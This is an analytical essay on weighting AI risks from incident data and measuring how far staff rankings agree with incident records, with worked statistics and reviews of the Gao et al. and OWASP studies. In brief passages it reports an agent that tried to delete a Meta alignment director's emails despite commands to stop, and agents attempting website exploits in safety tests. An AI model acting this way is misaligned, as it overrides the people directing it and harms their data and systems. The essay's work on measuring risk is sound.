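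According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the reported incidents in the whole database involve systems that generate video, voice or images. The share involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. In an earlier version of the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, most recent incidents caused by malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks. Counting CVE records would give the opposite impression, because CVE lists little except security flaws. A company can't determine from either source whether fraud or cyberattacks do more harm.

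Some categories have almost no recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident in the tracker scores above "negligible" for direct environmental damage, though the Delphi panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with extra mitigations. A data centre's electricity use builds up over years and rarely produces a news story with a date and a victim, so the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence against the panel's estimate.

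A company's internal log can include harms too minor for the press to report, and the company usually knows how much people used the product. The log is the best source for leaks and for agents that delete files, but it is a poor source for fraud. A company that sells a voice model, for example, may see a user generate a sentence but never learn that the recording was used in a call to defraud a pensioner.

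Legal reporting duties will not fill these gaps soon. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, European Union rules require serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but do not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers a handful of frontier developers, and only for catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries because AI has no comparable system in wide use.

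### From counts to weights

A coder reads each record and files it under one item of the list that the staff used. Some of these labels will be wrong, so the count needs a correction. Precision is the share of incidents filed under a category that belong there, and recall is the share of those belonging there that the coder found. The calculation is:

> corrected count = labelled incidents × precision / recall
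>
> harm = corrected count × mean severity
>
> rate = harm / exposure
>
> weight = harm of one risk / total harm of all risks

Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. The third line is optional. If the company wants weights based on rates, it divides each rate by the sum of the rates instead.

Suppose a coder labels 100 incidents as leaks of private information and another 100 as AI-enabled fraud. Recall is 0.6 for both. Precision is 0.9 for leaks but 0.3 for fraud, because in many of the fraud reports nobody has established that the criminals used AI.

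Of the 100 leak labels, 90 are correct. Those 90 are 60% of all the leaks in the file, so the file must contain 90 / 0.6 = 150. For fraud, the result is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The raw counts were equal, but leaks now have three times as many incidents. If the average leak costs $20,000 and the average fraud $120,000, fraud moves ahead:

| | Leaks | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled incidents | 100 | 100 |
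| Corrected count | 150 | 50 |
| Weight by number | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mean loss | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Total loss | $3 million | $6 million |
| Weight by total loss | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Sessions in which it could happen | 30 million | 120 million |
| Loss per million sessions | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Weight by rate | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last three rows reverse the order again, because the leaks came from a product that people used much less. All three pairs of weights are valid. The company should compare staff's answers with the weights by number if staff estimated how many incidents there would be, and with the weights by total loss if they judged total harm. The rate is useful for a different decision, such as whether to offer the product that had the leaks to four times as many customers.

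To measure precision, a second person rechecks a random sample of the incidents under each label. Measuring recall takes more work because the missed incidents are under other labels or among the records the coder discarded, so the second person has to sample the whole file. These samples are often small. If 3 of 10 rechecked fraud labels are correct, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 7% to 65%, and the corrected count could be from 11 to 109. Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian version of the correction, which carries this uncertainty through to the final ranks.

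Mean severity should be calculated only from incidents that the second person confirmed. Otherwise the 70 cases wrongly filed as fraud would count toward the average loss from fraud. Assuming that missed incidents were as severe as the ones the coder found could also distort the estimate. If the 60 missed leaks cost $5,000 each instead of $20,000, total losses from leaks fall from $3 million to $2.1 million.

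To score severity, a coder can start from the MIT tracker, which rates each incident from 1 to 5 on 13 kinds of harm. Averaging these levels would repeat the mistake described for the Delphi scale, so the company should first replace each level with a typical loss. It also has to decide whether to combine deaths and injuries with financial losses. It can put a dollar value on a life, as governments do when they assess road projects, or publish separate weights for financial losses and for deaths and injuries. Separate weights are easier to defend when the order of the risks depends on the dollar value chosen.

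### How CWE's Top 25 scores software weaknesses

Software security has had an outcome-based ranking of this kind for years. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of the types of mistake that make software vulnerable, such as failing to check what a user typed into a form. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, publishes a Top 25. It links each vulnerability in CVE to the type of weakness behind it, then gives each type a score:

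> frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)
>
> severity = (mean CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)
>
> score = frequency × severity × 100

CVSS is a standard severity rating for vulnerabilities, from 0 to 10. Suppose the number of vulnerabilities per type ranges from 1 to 5,001 and CVSS ratings range from 2 to 10. A type with 1,001 vulnerabilities and a mean rating of 8 gets 0.2 × 0.75 × 100 = 15. A type with 3,001 vulnerabilities and a mean rating of 4 gets 0.6 × 0.25 × 100, which is also 15.

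If we multiplied count by mean severity without first subtracting the lowest rating, the second type would score higher, at about 12,000 to 8,000. The subtraction makes a 4 look much milder compared with an 8. This matters less for CVSS, whose points are not amounts, than for money, where an $8 million loss is twice a $4 million loss. A company that records its losses in dollars should therefore leave out the subtraction.

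The formula also gives the rarest type a score of zero, however severe it is. That may be tolerable for software bugs, which number in the tens of thousands each year, but it would give no weight to the AI risks that people fear most.

CVSS rates how much harm a vulnerability could do, not how much it did, so the Top 25 is only partly a ranking of outcomes. MITRE has also published a ranking limited to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which is closer to realised risk. The most useful part for an AI company to copy is MITRE's routine of stating its formula, applying it to public data and repeating the exercise. Outsiders can then check the order and see how it changes.

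### Large entries, double labels and duplicates

In the AI Incident Database, a small scam and a large one can each count as one entry. Incident 1482 is an extortion scam in which criminals apparently imitated the voice of a man's daughter to get $13,000. Incident 1824, added in November 2026, is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly took over $28 million from more than 20,000 people.

Mean severity makes up for this if the company measures the loss per entry. But the mean of these two entries is about $14 million, and nearly all of that comes from one gang. It makes sense to calculate the weights with and without the largest entry in each category. If the order changes, readers should know that it depends on a single case. A company that counts victims instead of entries has to use the loss per victim, or it will count the size of the Taiwanese case twice.

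*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives a more extreme example. It counts entries in the AI Incident Database about conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm in the United States, or failed to discourage it, and finds two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. These entries described an estimated 2 harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The increase came from composite entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The estimate rose at least 5,000-fold because OpenAI published a number, so the rise doesn't show how much the harm itself increased.

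Incidents that fit two categories can also distort the weights. Incident 1591 concerns a teenager's suicide to which an AI-generated video allegedly contributed. Atherton put it in the group for chatbots and self-harm, but it could also have gone under synthetic media. If a coder counts such incidents in full under both categories, categories that overlap with others gain weight. The coder could instead count half of the incident in each category, or file it under the most serious harm and record the technology in a separate field. Filing it under one harm is simpler and fits a list of harms better. Splitting is still useful for checking whether the choice changes the order of the categories.

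Counting news stories as events creates duplicates. The totals in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) suggest that the collection had about four reports per incident, and a famous case may have dozens. Grouping the stories by event helps, but an old harm can return as a new entry when somebody sues or a local newspaper finds a new angle. On 2 December 2026, for example, the OECD's monitor listed Anthropic's use of pirated books, with a Croatian novelist among the affected authors, although the $1.5 billion settlement over those books dated from 2025. A coder should give each harm an identifier based on who was hurt, by what system and when, and attach later lawsuits to the original entry.

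### Press attention

The correction for recall accounts for incidents in the database that the coder missed, but not for incidents that never entered it. Suppose half of all leaks reach the press but only a tenth of frauds do, because victims are ashamed. The corrected counts of 150 leaks and 50 frauds would then represent 300 actual leaks and 500 actual frauds.

A company can sometimes estimate the missing share by comparing two sources, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch. For example, a press database might contain 60 leaks and a regulator's list of complaints 50, with 20 in both. The press database then contains 40% of the leaks on the regulator's list. If it also contains 40% of all leaks, there were 60 / 0.4 = 150.

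This estimate assumes that an incident's appearance in one source doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. But journalists read regulators' announcements, and victims complain after seeing the news. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 150 is better treated as a minimum.

Media attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. A theme can lose share because the harm became rarer or because editors lost interest, for example after running several stories about lawyers who filed invented citations.

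The framework suggests comparing trends instead of levels. If the press reports 10% of leaks every year, a doubling in reported leaks means that leaks have doubled, even if nobody knows what share is reported. This helps identify which risks are growing, but it can't produce weights for a single year, and it fails if press attention has changed.

### Exposure

Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Over those years, far more people started using AI. If incidents double while hours of use triple, the number of incidents per hour falls by a third.

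Each risk needs its own measure of exposure, rather than the number of users for all of them. For leaks, the measure might be the number of sessions in which an assistant could read personal files. For agents that delete data, it might be the number of hours they ran with permission to delete it. For voice-clone fraud, the people at risk are those who might answer the phone, most of whom have never used the voice model.

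A developer can take its own figures from usage logs. Outsiders rarely can, so the framework grades the evidence by strength. The strongest evidence is a number taken directly from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings. The next strongest is an estimate that an analyst builds from partial sources, such as census figures and a survey of how many people have received scam calls. If there are no sources to combine, experts give a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, the researchers advise giving no estimate.

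The method then sorts risks into four groups by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. A risk is "escalating" if both rise and "receding" if both fall. It is "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises. Risks whose trends are too uncertain are not classified.

A company without exposure data can still compare staff rankings with total harm, which doesn't require it. If the company wants a rate, it should give a range. In the earlier example, leaks had twice the loss per session of fraud. But if the number of sessions behind the leaks might have been 90 million rather than 30 million, the rate for leaks could also be two-thirds of the rate for fraud, so the company can't tell which rate is higher.

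### Reporting delay

AI agents reached Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, but the case became public only in September. Anyone who counted such incidents in July would have missed it. Staff who already knew about it would have seemed alarmist compared with the public record, although they were better informed.

The delay can be shorter. In late October 2026, agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during tests by the safety company Trajectory Labs. Epoch's report is dated 15 November. Two cases are too few to calculate a typical delay, and incidents that are still secret can't be counted.

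A second delay occurs after disclosure, while the case waits for someone to add it to a database. Atherton's batch for May to July includes agent incidents from 23 February and 18 March but omits several from late July that he had not processed by the cutoff, so the 7% share for agents and cybersecurity doesn't reflect everything known at the time. The same batch contains a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's counts for past years also keep changing.

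*Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) explains that recent incidents are less likely to have been reported yet, which creates a false impression that cyberattacks are becoming rarer. The delays also differ between industries. If they differ between AI risks too, they will change the order of the risks as well as the totals.

Suppose that 80% of deepfake scams but only 40% of agent incidents become public within three months, and that last quarter's record shows 20 of each. Dividing by those shares gives 25 scams and 50 agent incidents. To estimate the shares, the company needs to know when older incidents happened and when they were disclosed. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* shows the gap between each incident and its first report. For a new kind of incident, these gaps will look too short, because the incidents that take longest to be reported are not yet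 in the record.

Disclosure delays can also distort the severity of recorded incidents. *Months to Minutes* (2022), a study by Bitsight, which sells security ratings, found that organisations took over 70 days on average to disclose a moderate or worse cyber incident after discovering it, compared with 34 days for a minor one. If AI companies behave similarly, the records will understate both the number of recent incidents and their average severity.

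The easiest precaution is to wait. A company that runs its survey in December could count incidents from the twelve months to June, using everything published by December. This leaves out the most recent half-year, which matters when agents are changing quickly, so the company may want to show the later incidents separately as a provisional count. It should also date incidents by when they happened. Dating them by when an editor added them would put the 2021 arrest in 2026.

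### When the count is zero

If a category has no incidents, the formula gives it a weight of zero, but the company knows only that the risk was too small to produce a recorded incident in the use so far.

Suppose an incident has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

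> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no incidents in a million sessions, the 95% upper bound is about three per million. If the company expects 50 million sessions next year, a clean record is compatible with up to 150 incidents.

The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed any incident. If it detects only one incident in ten, the bound rises to 30 per million, or 1,500 incidents. The assumption that sessions are independent is doubtful too, because they share the same model and safeguards. A million sessions can all go well until somebody finds a way round the safeguards and posts it online.

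We can learn very little about the risk of catastrophes from the record so far. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing one within five years, or just under 5% a year if spread evenly. No catastrophe of that size has happened in the four years or so since ChatGPT launched, but at the panel's rate there was about an 82% chance of seeing none. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence against the panel's estimate, or against a similar one from an employee.

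By the same reasoning, a count of zero incidents does little to restrict a risk's weight. Seeing no incidents over a period is compatible with an average of up to three per period. In the earlier example, leaks cost $3 million and fraud $6 million. If a third risk had no recorded incidents and one incident would cost $1 million, its expected loss would lie between zero and $3 million, and its weight between 0 and 0.25. If one incident would cost $100 billion, its weight could be anything from 0 to almost 1.

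So a company should not print a zero in the table of weights. It can give the upper bound for risks of moderate severity. For possible catastrophes, it should write that the records cannot determine a weight, and leave those risks out of the comparison with the staff's ranking.

### Near misses and test results

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence for risks with no recorded harm. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop.

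The obvious objection to giving a near miss the severity of the accident it might have become is that nobody was hurt. Scoring this way will make a team that catches and records every error appear more dangerous than one that keeps no log. A near miss is also evidence that a safeguard worked, even if the safeguard was only a person who noticed in time.

One way to count near misses is to estimate how often they would have caused harm. If a company logs 40 near misses, judges that one in ten would normally have caused a loss, and puts that loss at $500,000, the expected loss is 40 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $2 million. But the one-in-ten figure is usually the opinion of the company's own staff, so weights that include it are no longer an independent check on what staff believe. The company should therefore report the weights with and without near misses.

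When researchers evaluate a model, before or after release, they have the advantage of knowing the number of trials. If the model never helps with a forbidden task in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the chance that it helps is 1% per attempt. That figure applies only to the prompts the researchers tried. Real attackers may be more persistent, and ordinary users will hardly ever ask for such help. Testers may also switch off safeguards to see what the model can do, and those tests don't measure how often the safeguards would fail.

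Incident counts can include test results without anyone noticing. Of the 12 entries about chatbots and self-harm that the framework's researchers found for 2025, three were reports of safety tests, in which chatbots gave dangerous answers to people who were testing for such answers. These tests show that a harm was possible and that the safeguards of the time did not prevent it, which is useful to know when no actual harm has been recorded. A coder should mark these entries as tests and leave them out of the number of people harmed.

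## Measuring how far the two lists agree

Once staff answers and incident records produce weights for the same list of risks, a company can compare the two sets of weights item by item. People will also want a single number for overall agreement. Several measures provide one, but each leaves something out, and chance can change all of them substantially when the list is short.

### Rank correlations

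Suppose staff rank five harms in this order: fraud, leaks, bad medical advice, deleted files, deepfakes. The incident records put leaks first, followed by fraud, medical advice, deepfakes and deleted files. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each harm:

> *ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Four of the harms differ by one place and medical advice doesn't differ at all, so the sum is 4 and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. The formula works only if no two harms tie. If some do, each tied harm gets the average of the places they occupy, and *ρ* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks.

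Kendall's rank correlation compares the harms in pairs:

> *τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Five harms make ten pairs. The two lists agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two, so *τ* is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. This is easier to explain to a manager, because it means that 80% of the pairs are in the same order on both lists. When there are ties, a common version called tau-b reduces the denominator to allow for them.

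The 0.8 and the 0.6 describe the same two lists, so a company shouldn't compare one year's *ρ* with another year's *τ*. A single harm that is far out of place also lowers *ρ* more than *τ*. If staff rank a harm first that comes last in the records, and the other four keep their order, *ρ* is 0 and *τ* is 0.2.

Both correlations depend only on the order of the weights. Suppose staff give five risks weights of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, while the incident-derived weights in the same order are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Both correlations are 1, although a company that budgeted by the incident-derived weights would spend very differently from one that budgeted by the staff's weights. A simple measure of this difference is the share of the total weight that would have to move to turn one set into the other. Here it is 0.80 − 0.22 = 0.58.

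Rank correlations also give every part of the list equal weight. Swapping the first and second risks changes the correlation as much as swapping the last two, but a company that can fund only three projects cares mainly about the top of the list.

### Overlap of the top *k*

If three of the staff's top five risks are also among the top five in the records, the overlap for *k* = 5 is 3 out of 5. This is a natural measure for a company that can fund only *k* projects, but it leaves out the order within the top *k* and all the rankings below it. With *k* = 5, a risk ranked fifth on one list and sixth on the other counts as a complete miss.

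The overlap also needs a comparison with chance. Two random orderings of *n* risks share *k*²/*n* of their top *k* on average. With 24 risks and *k* = 5, that is about one, so an overlap of three would be well above chance. With eight risks it is about three, and any two top fives must share at least two risks because they have ten places between them and only eight risks to fill them.

### Cohen's kappa

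Cohen's kappa doesn't compare staff with records. It measures whether two people who code the same incidents file them in the same way, after allowing for the agreement they would reach by chance:

> *κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each one is a leak. Both mark the same incident as a leak, each also marks two that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 95. They agree on 96% of the incidents, but on only one of the five that at least one of them called a leak. Because each coder marks 3% of the incidents as leaks, we would expect them to agree on about 94.2% by chance (0.03² + 0.97²), so kappa is only 0.31.

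A high kappa doesn't prove that the codes are correct, since two coders can share a misunderstanding. A single kappa for a whole list can also hide poor agreement on rare categories, so it is worth publishing one for each category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used spot checks to improve the automatic coding in its tracker but has not completed a systematic validation study. A company that uses the tracker's codes should have two people recode a sample.

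### Why eight or ten risks are too few

If staff ranked eight risks at random, *ρ* would be at least 0.5 or at most −0.5 about one time in five. With 24 risks, that would happen about one time in eighty.

A confidence interval shows the problem more directly. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives a formula that Bonett and Wright studied and found fairly accurate. For a 95% interval, it is:

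> limits = tanh( artanh(*ρ*) ± 1.96 × √((1 + *ρ*²/2) / (*n* − 3)) )

The functions tanh and artanh, which any spreadsheet has, keep the limits between −1 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the interval runs from −0.36 to 0.90 for eight risks, from −0.23 to 0.87 for ten, and from 0.10 to 0.76 for 24. A company that ranks eight or ten risks therefore can't tell moderate agreement from none.

Surveying more staff doesn't narrow this interval, because *n* is the number of risks. The formula treats the risks as a random sample from a much longer list, which a company's list never is. The interval is therefore best read as a rough indication of how much the result could change if the list had contained other risks. Surveying more staff does reduce the separate uncertainty about how much the result would change with other respondents.

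### The study by Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues sorted incidents into the same categories as their respondents' concerns, so we can use their figures to see how these statistics behave on real data. They studied downstream developers, so we can't infer from their results what staff at frontier developers think.

The July 2025 version of their paper is titled *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. The newest version replaces "Safety" with "Failures" in its title, but has the same participant numbers and the same counts and average scores for the developers' concerns. Both versions describe 18 interviews, of which the researchers analysed 16.

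The new title narrows the subject to failures of an AI component that cause immediate technical harm, although the interviewers had asked about "AI safety". According to the July version, they redirected participants who raised topics as distant as carbon emissions or superintelligence. The absence of such risks from the results is therefore not evidence that developers are unconcerned about them.

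Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users for interviews. Seventeen booked one and 13 turned up. The researchers added five people from their own network, making 18, then dropped two whose answers weren't useful. Each interview took about an hour and covered choosing a model, development and testing, and what happens after release. The researchers grouped the interviewees' concerns into eight types, under the headings of data, model behaviour and misuse. No new themes appeared after the 13th interview.

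They then turned the eight concerns into survey questions and recruited 130 people on Prolific. They removed 27 for lack of experience, 15 because of their project descriptions and two for failing attention checks, which left 86 practitioners. These practitioners rated each concern from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important"). Of the 86, 47% had only one or two years of experience with deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.

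For the list of recorded harms, the researchers downloaded all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database on 13 January 2025. Two of the researchers independently assigned each incident to one or more of the eight concerns. After two practice rounds of 50 incidents, with discussion, their agreement (kappa) was 0.71, which they describe as good. They coded the rest in batches of 100 and settled disagreements as they went.

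A kappa of 0.71 is fairly good, but it is weak evidence of agreement on the rarest concerns. The full set contained four incidents about pre-training data and 18 about leaks. A typical sample of 100 incidents would include at most one about pre-training data and roughly two about leaks, so the coders could have disagreed on all of them with little effect on kappa.

### Comparing the ranks

Gao and colleagues don't calculate a correlation between their respondents' concerns and the incident counts. The ranks and correlations below are new calculations from their published figures. Rank 1 is the highest score or count.

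| Concern | Survey score (rank) | Interviewees who raised it (rank) | Incidents (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 4.56 (1) | 7 (4) | 66 (5) |
| Data leaks from the model | 4.55 (2) | 8 (2.5) | 18 (7) |
| Pre-training data | 4.52 (3) | 5 (6.5) | 4 (8) |
| Data management | 4.35 (4.5) | 4 (8) | 27 (6) |
| Malicious use | 4.35 (4.5) | 5 (6.5) | 242 (4) |
| Reliability and robustness | 4.27 (6) | 8 (2.5) | 440 (1) |
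| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 (7) | 13 (1) | 283 (2) |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 (8) | 6 (5) | 270 (3) |

The squared differences between the survey and incident rankings add up to 143.5. The short formula for Spearman's correlation gives −0.71, and the version that allows for the tie gives −0.72. The correlation between the interview and incident rankings is +0.51.

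| Measure | Survey and incidents | Interviews and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's *ρ* | −0.72 | +0.51 |
| 95% interval for *ρ* | −0.96 to +0.08 | −0.36 to +0.90 |
| Kendall's *τ* (tau-b) | −0.47 | +0.37 |
| Overlap of the top three | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Chance could explain both the survey result, in which developers' priorities look nearly reversed, and the interview result, in which developers seem to have a fair idea of what goes wrong. Both intervals include zero, and neither overlap is unusual. Two random orderings of eight concerns would have no top-three concern in common 18% of the time, and at least two in common 29% of the time.

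### Why neither figure settles the matter

The interviewees and survey respondents were different developers. Interviewees raised whatever concerns came to mind, whereas survey respondents judged every concern they were shown. A concern could therefore come up often in interviews because it was easy to think of, even if it was not especially important. Harmful output came up in 13 of the 16 interviews, perhaps because chatbots that say offensive things are well known, but it ranked seventh in the survey.

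The interview ranks also depend on very few people. Malicious use ranks joint sixth because it came up in five interviews, and three more would have put it level with reliability, in joint second. Excluding just one concern, data leaks, raises the interview correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

The survey has more respondents, but the average scores for the concerns span only 4.21 to 4.56, partly because rating scales push answers together. Assuming everyone answered, irresponsible use would have tied with harmful output if three people had each rated it one point higher. The negative correlation holds even without such small differences. The scores fall into three clusters: the top three, the two at 4.35 and the bottom three. If we treat the concerns within each cluster as tied, the correlation strengthens to −0.88. It comes from the 0.25-point gap between the top and bottom clusters, which is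 harder to attribute to chance.

The scores are also too close together for a useful comparison of weights. If each score is divided by the total, 43% of the weight would have to move to match the incident counts. Even if the same eight scores had been in the same order as the incidents, 40% would have had to move.

The result is weaker if we instead rank the concerns by the share of respondents who called each one "very important" or "extremely important". That share ranges from 97% for fine-tuning data to 78% for harmful output, and the resulting ranking has a correlation of −0.49 with incidents. Respondents were divided on harmful output, though its average of 4.24 doesn't show this. 56% called it extremely important, the third-highest figure on the list, but 22% rated it below very important.

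The wording of the survey also matters, because it asked how important it was to check for or mitigate each problem. Developers can inspect the data they use to fine-tune a model, but they have little control over what customers do with the finished product. Some may have rated data problems highly because they can do something about them.

A more serious problem is that three of the eight concerns are causes of harm, and news reports seldom reveal causes. Gao and colleagues note that data problems are less often reported in the database because it records incidents from the user's point of view. A respondent who ranks fine-tuning data first may be trying to prevent the kind of harm seen in many of the 283 incidents of harmful output.

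It seems fairer to compare only the five concerns about how a system behaves or how people use it: leaks, harmful output, reliability, malicious use and irresponsible use. The survey correlation is then −0.6, so the dataset items don't explain all of the disagreement. But with only five items, 42 of the 120 possible orderings (35%) would give a correlation at least that far from zero, and the 95% interval runs from −0.98 to +0.67. For the interviews, the correlation falls to 0.41.

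Finally, many of the incidents involve systems that the respondents don't build. About 43% of the incidents involved computer vision, compared with 15% of the respondents' projects. Safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill people or cause serious damage, accounted for 20% of the incidents and 9% of the projects. The researchers' typical example of a reliability failure is a self-driving car that runs a red light. Somebody who builds a customer-service chatbot may be right to rank reliability lower than it ranks in the database. A fairer test would use only incidents involving systems like those the respondents build.

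### Do developers neglect misuse and over-reliance?

Gao and colleagues write that misuse accounts for a large part of the incidents, yet fewer interviewees mentioned it and irresponsible use had the lowest survey score. They take this as a sign of "a lack of attention from downstream developers". They count relying too much on a system's output as irresponsible use. One of their examples is an employer that dismissed staff because of an automated decision no human had reviewed.

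The survey does not support this conclusion for malicious use. It ties for fourth in the survey and ranks fourth in the incidents, the closest match in the table. In the interviews, malicious use came up as often as pre-training data and more often than data management.

The case is better for irresponsible use, which is eighth in the survey and third in the records. But reliability and harmful output are also five places lower in the survey than in the records. For those two, Gao and colleagues suggest instead that developers know about the problems, because many interviewees raised them, but may not mitigate them well. They therefore judge awareness of reliability and harmful output from the interviews, and awareness of irresponsible use partly from the survey. The interviews alone are weak evidence for this contrast, since six people mentioned irresponsible use and eight mentioned reliability.

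Which concern comes last in the survey also depends on the measure. Irresponsible use ranks last, but 81% of respondents called it very or extremely important, compared with 78% for harmful output.

The eight incident counts depend on how the coders handled overlaps. They add up to 1,350 labels for 874 incidents. The coders recorded both a reliability failure and irresponsible use in about 132 incidents (15.1%), nearly half of all the incidents of irresponsible use. When an employer trusts an unreliable hiring tool, for example, a developer who makes the tool more reliable is working on the same problem. If the coders had filed these cases under reliability alone, irresponsible use would have fallen to about 138 incidents, behind malicious use, and the survey correlation would have changed from −0.72 to −0.63.

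Another part of the survey, where respondents reported how often they took various precautions, provides better evidence for the conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 4, testing for problems with model behaviour averaged 3.22, compared with 2.94 for misuse. The difference is moderate and unlikely to be due to chance. Developers also refined their models less often to address misuse (2.98) than model behaviour (3.24). These are self-reports, and testing for data problems scored about as low as testing for misuse, at 2.95. Still, they suggest that developers do less work on misuse than on model behaviour, and this evidence doesn't depend on comparing their opinions with the database.

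I accept that misuse and over-reliance cause much recorded harm and that these developers test for them less than for model behaviour, but I don't accept that the developers underrate them as risks. The researchers note that their interviewees didn't necessarily build the systems in the database, so they offer "directional discussions" rather than direct links.

### How to report agreement

A company should report the correlation with two intervals, one for the choice of risks and one for the choice of respondents. To calculate the second, it draws a random sample of the same size from its respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranks and the correlation. After a thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. If the survey sampled each role separately, the redraws should too. Gao and colleagues have published their survey responses and incident codes,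 so anyone could do this for their study.

Readers also need to see the individual risks. A simple plot has the staff's rank on the horizontal axis and the incident rank on the vertical axis, with a labelled dot for each risk and a diagonal line where the two ranks are equal. A horizontal bar through each dot can show how far its staff rank moved in the thousand draws, and a vertical bar can show the uncertainty from coding errors. In a plot of the eight concerns above, malicious use would lie almost on the diagonal and five others would be exactly five places away from it, which readers couldn't work out from the −0.72 alone.

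The text beside such a plot might read like this, with invented figures:

Across 12 harms, the Spearman correlation between staff's estimates of frequency and the corrected incident counts was 0.45. The 95% interval was −0.20 to 0.82 when accounting for the choice of harms, and 0.36 to 0.53 when accounting for the choice of respondents. Two of the staff's top three harms were also among the top three in the records, compared with an average of 0.75 for a random ranking. Agreement between the two coders, measured by kappa, was 0.74 overall but below 0.4 for two harms, which the plot marks with hollow dots.

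The company should also write down its method before anyone sees the results. From one published table, reasonable choices have produced survey correlations from −0.88 to −0.49 and interview correlations from 0.41 to 0.77. Somebody who wants to show that developers are out of touch can pick the first of these figures, and somebody who wants to defend them can pick the last. A plan should settle at least the following:

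- which survey question the comparison uses, and whether it ranks risks by average, median or share of respondents
- which incident database and dates count, and which kinds of system
- which items are causes and stay out of the comparison
- whether an incident can count under several risks
- which statistic is the main one, and how it treats ties
- what result would lead the company to look again at its priorities, and for which risks

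The coders should finish their work without seeing the staff's ranking, because a coder who knows that colleagues put leaks first may find more leaks. If somebody thinks of a better analysis afterwards, the company can publish it next to the planned one and say which came first.

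## A practitioners' ranking checked against 6,639 incidents

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks that companies use to plan their defences. Practitioners' judgment alone had decided the order of the risks in earlier editions. This time the project also counted incidents, and Lambros and Wilson analysed how well practitioners' votes matched the incident counts. They labelled more than seven times as many records as Gao and colleagues did. The voters were security practitioners, though, not a frontier developer's staff.

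Lambros co-leads the OWASP project and Wilson founded and leads it, so they were checking their own list. They call the analysis exploratory and stress that it is not an official OWASP release. No outsider has reviewed it, and the author who produced the ranking also acted as its statistical reviewer. But they finalized the model before looking at any results, and they have published the labels, the reviewer's decisions and the code. Other researchers can recompute the figures but can't trace individual records back to the source databases, because the published files identify records by internal numbers.

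### About 29 voters

According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the new edition, and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) describes earlier editions as based on votes by hundreds of practitioners. The survey that Lambros and Wilson used had only about 29 respondents. Their paper doesn't describe who the respondents were or how OWASP recruited them. The respondents scored 20 candidate risks for importance, and the expert ranking orders the risks by median rank.

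Even 29 voters can settle the top of a list if they agree. Prompt Injection ranked first, with an interval of 1 to 2. Misinformation ranked 13th, with an interval of 9 to 16, so another 29 people might have ranked it several places higher or lower.

### Mostly vulnerability reports

The dataset contains 7,714 records, of which 6,639 were labelled. Of the labelled records, 95% came from the vulnerability registers CVE, GHSA and OSV, and the other 342 came from AIAAIC.

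The registers list a flaw even if the software's maker fixed it before anyone lost anything, so a vulnerability report doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. Most of the records show only that somebody found a flaw, although Wilson says in OWASP's press release that the project tested its experts against "thousands of real-world incidents".

The calculation also leaves out severity. Each record counts once, whether the flaw exposes one user's chat or a hospital's patient files. The practitioners scored importance, and many of them presumably considered severity, so their ranking could differ from the count even if they were perfectly informed and the count had no errors.

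### How good were the labels?

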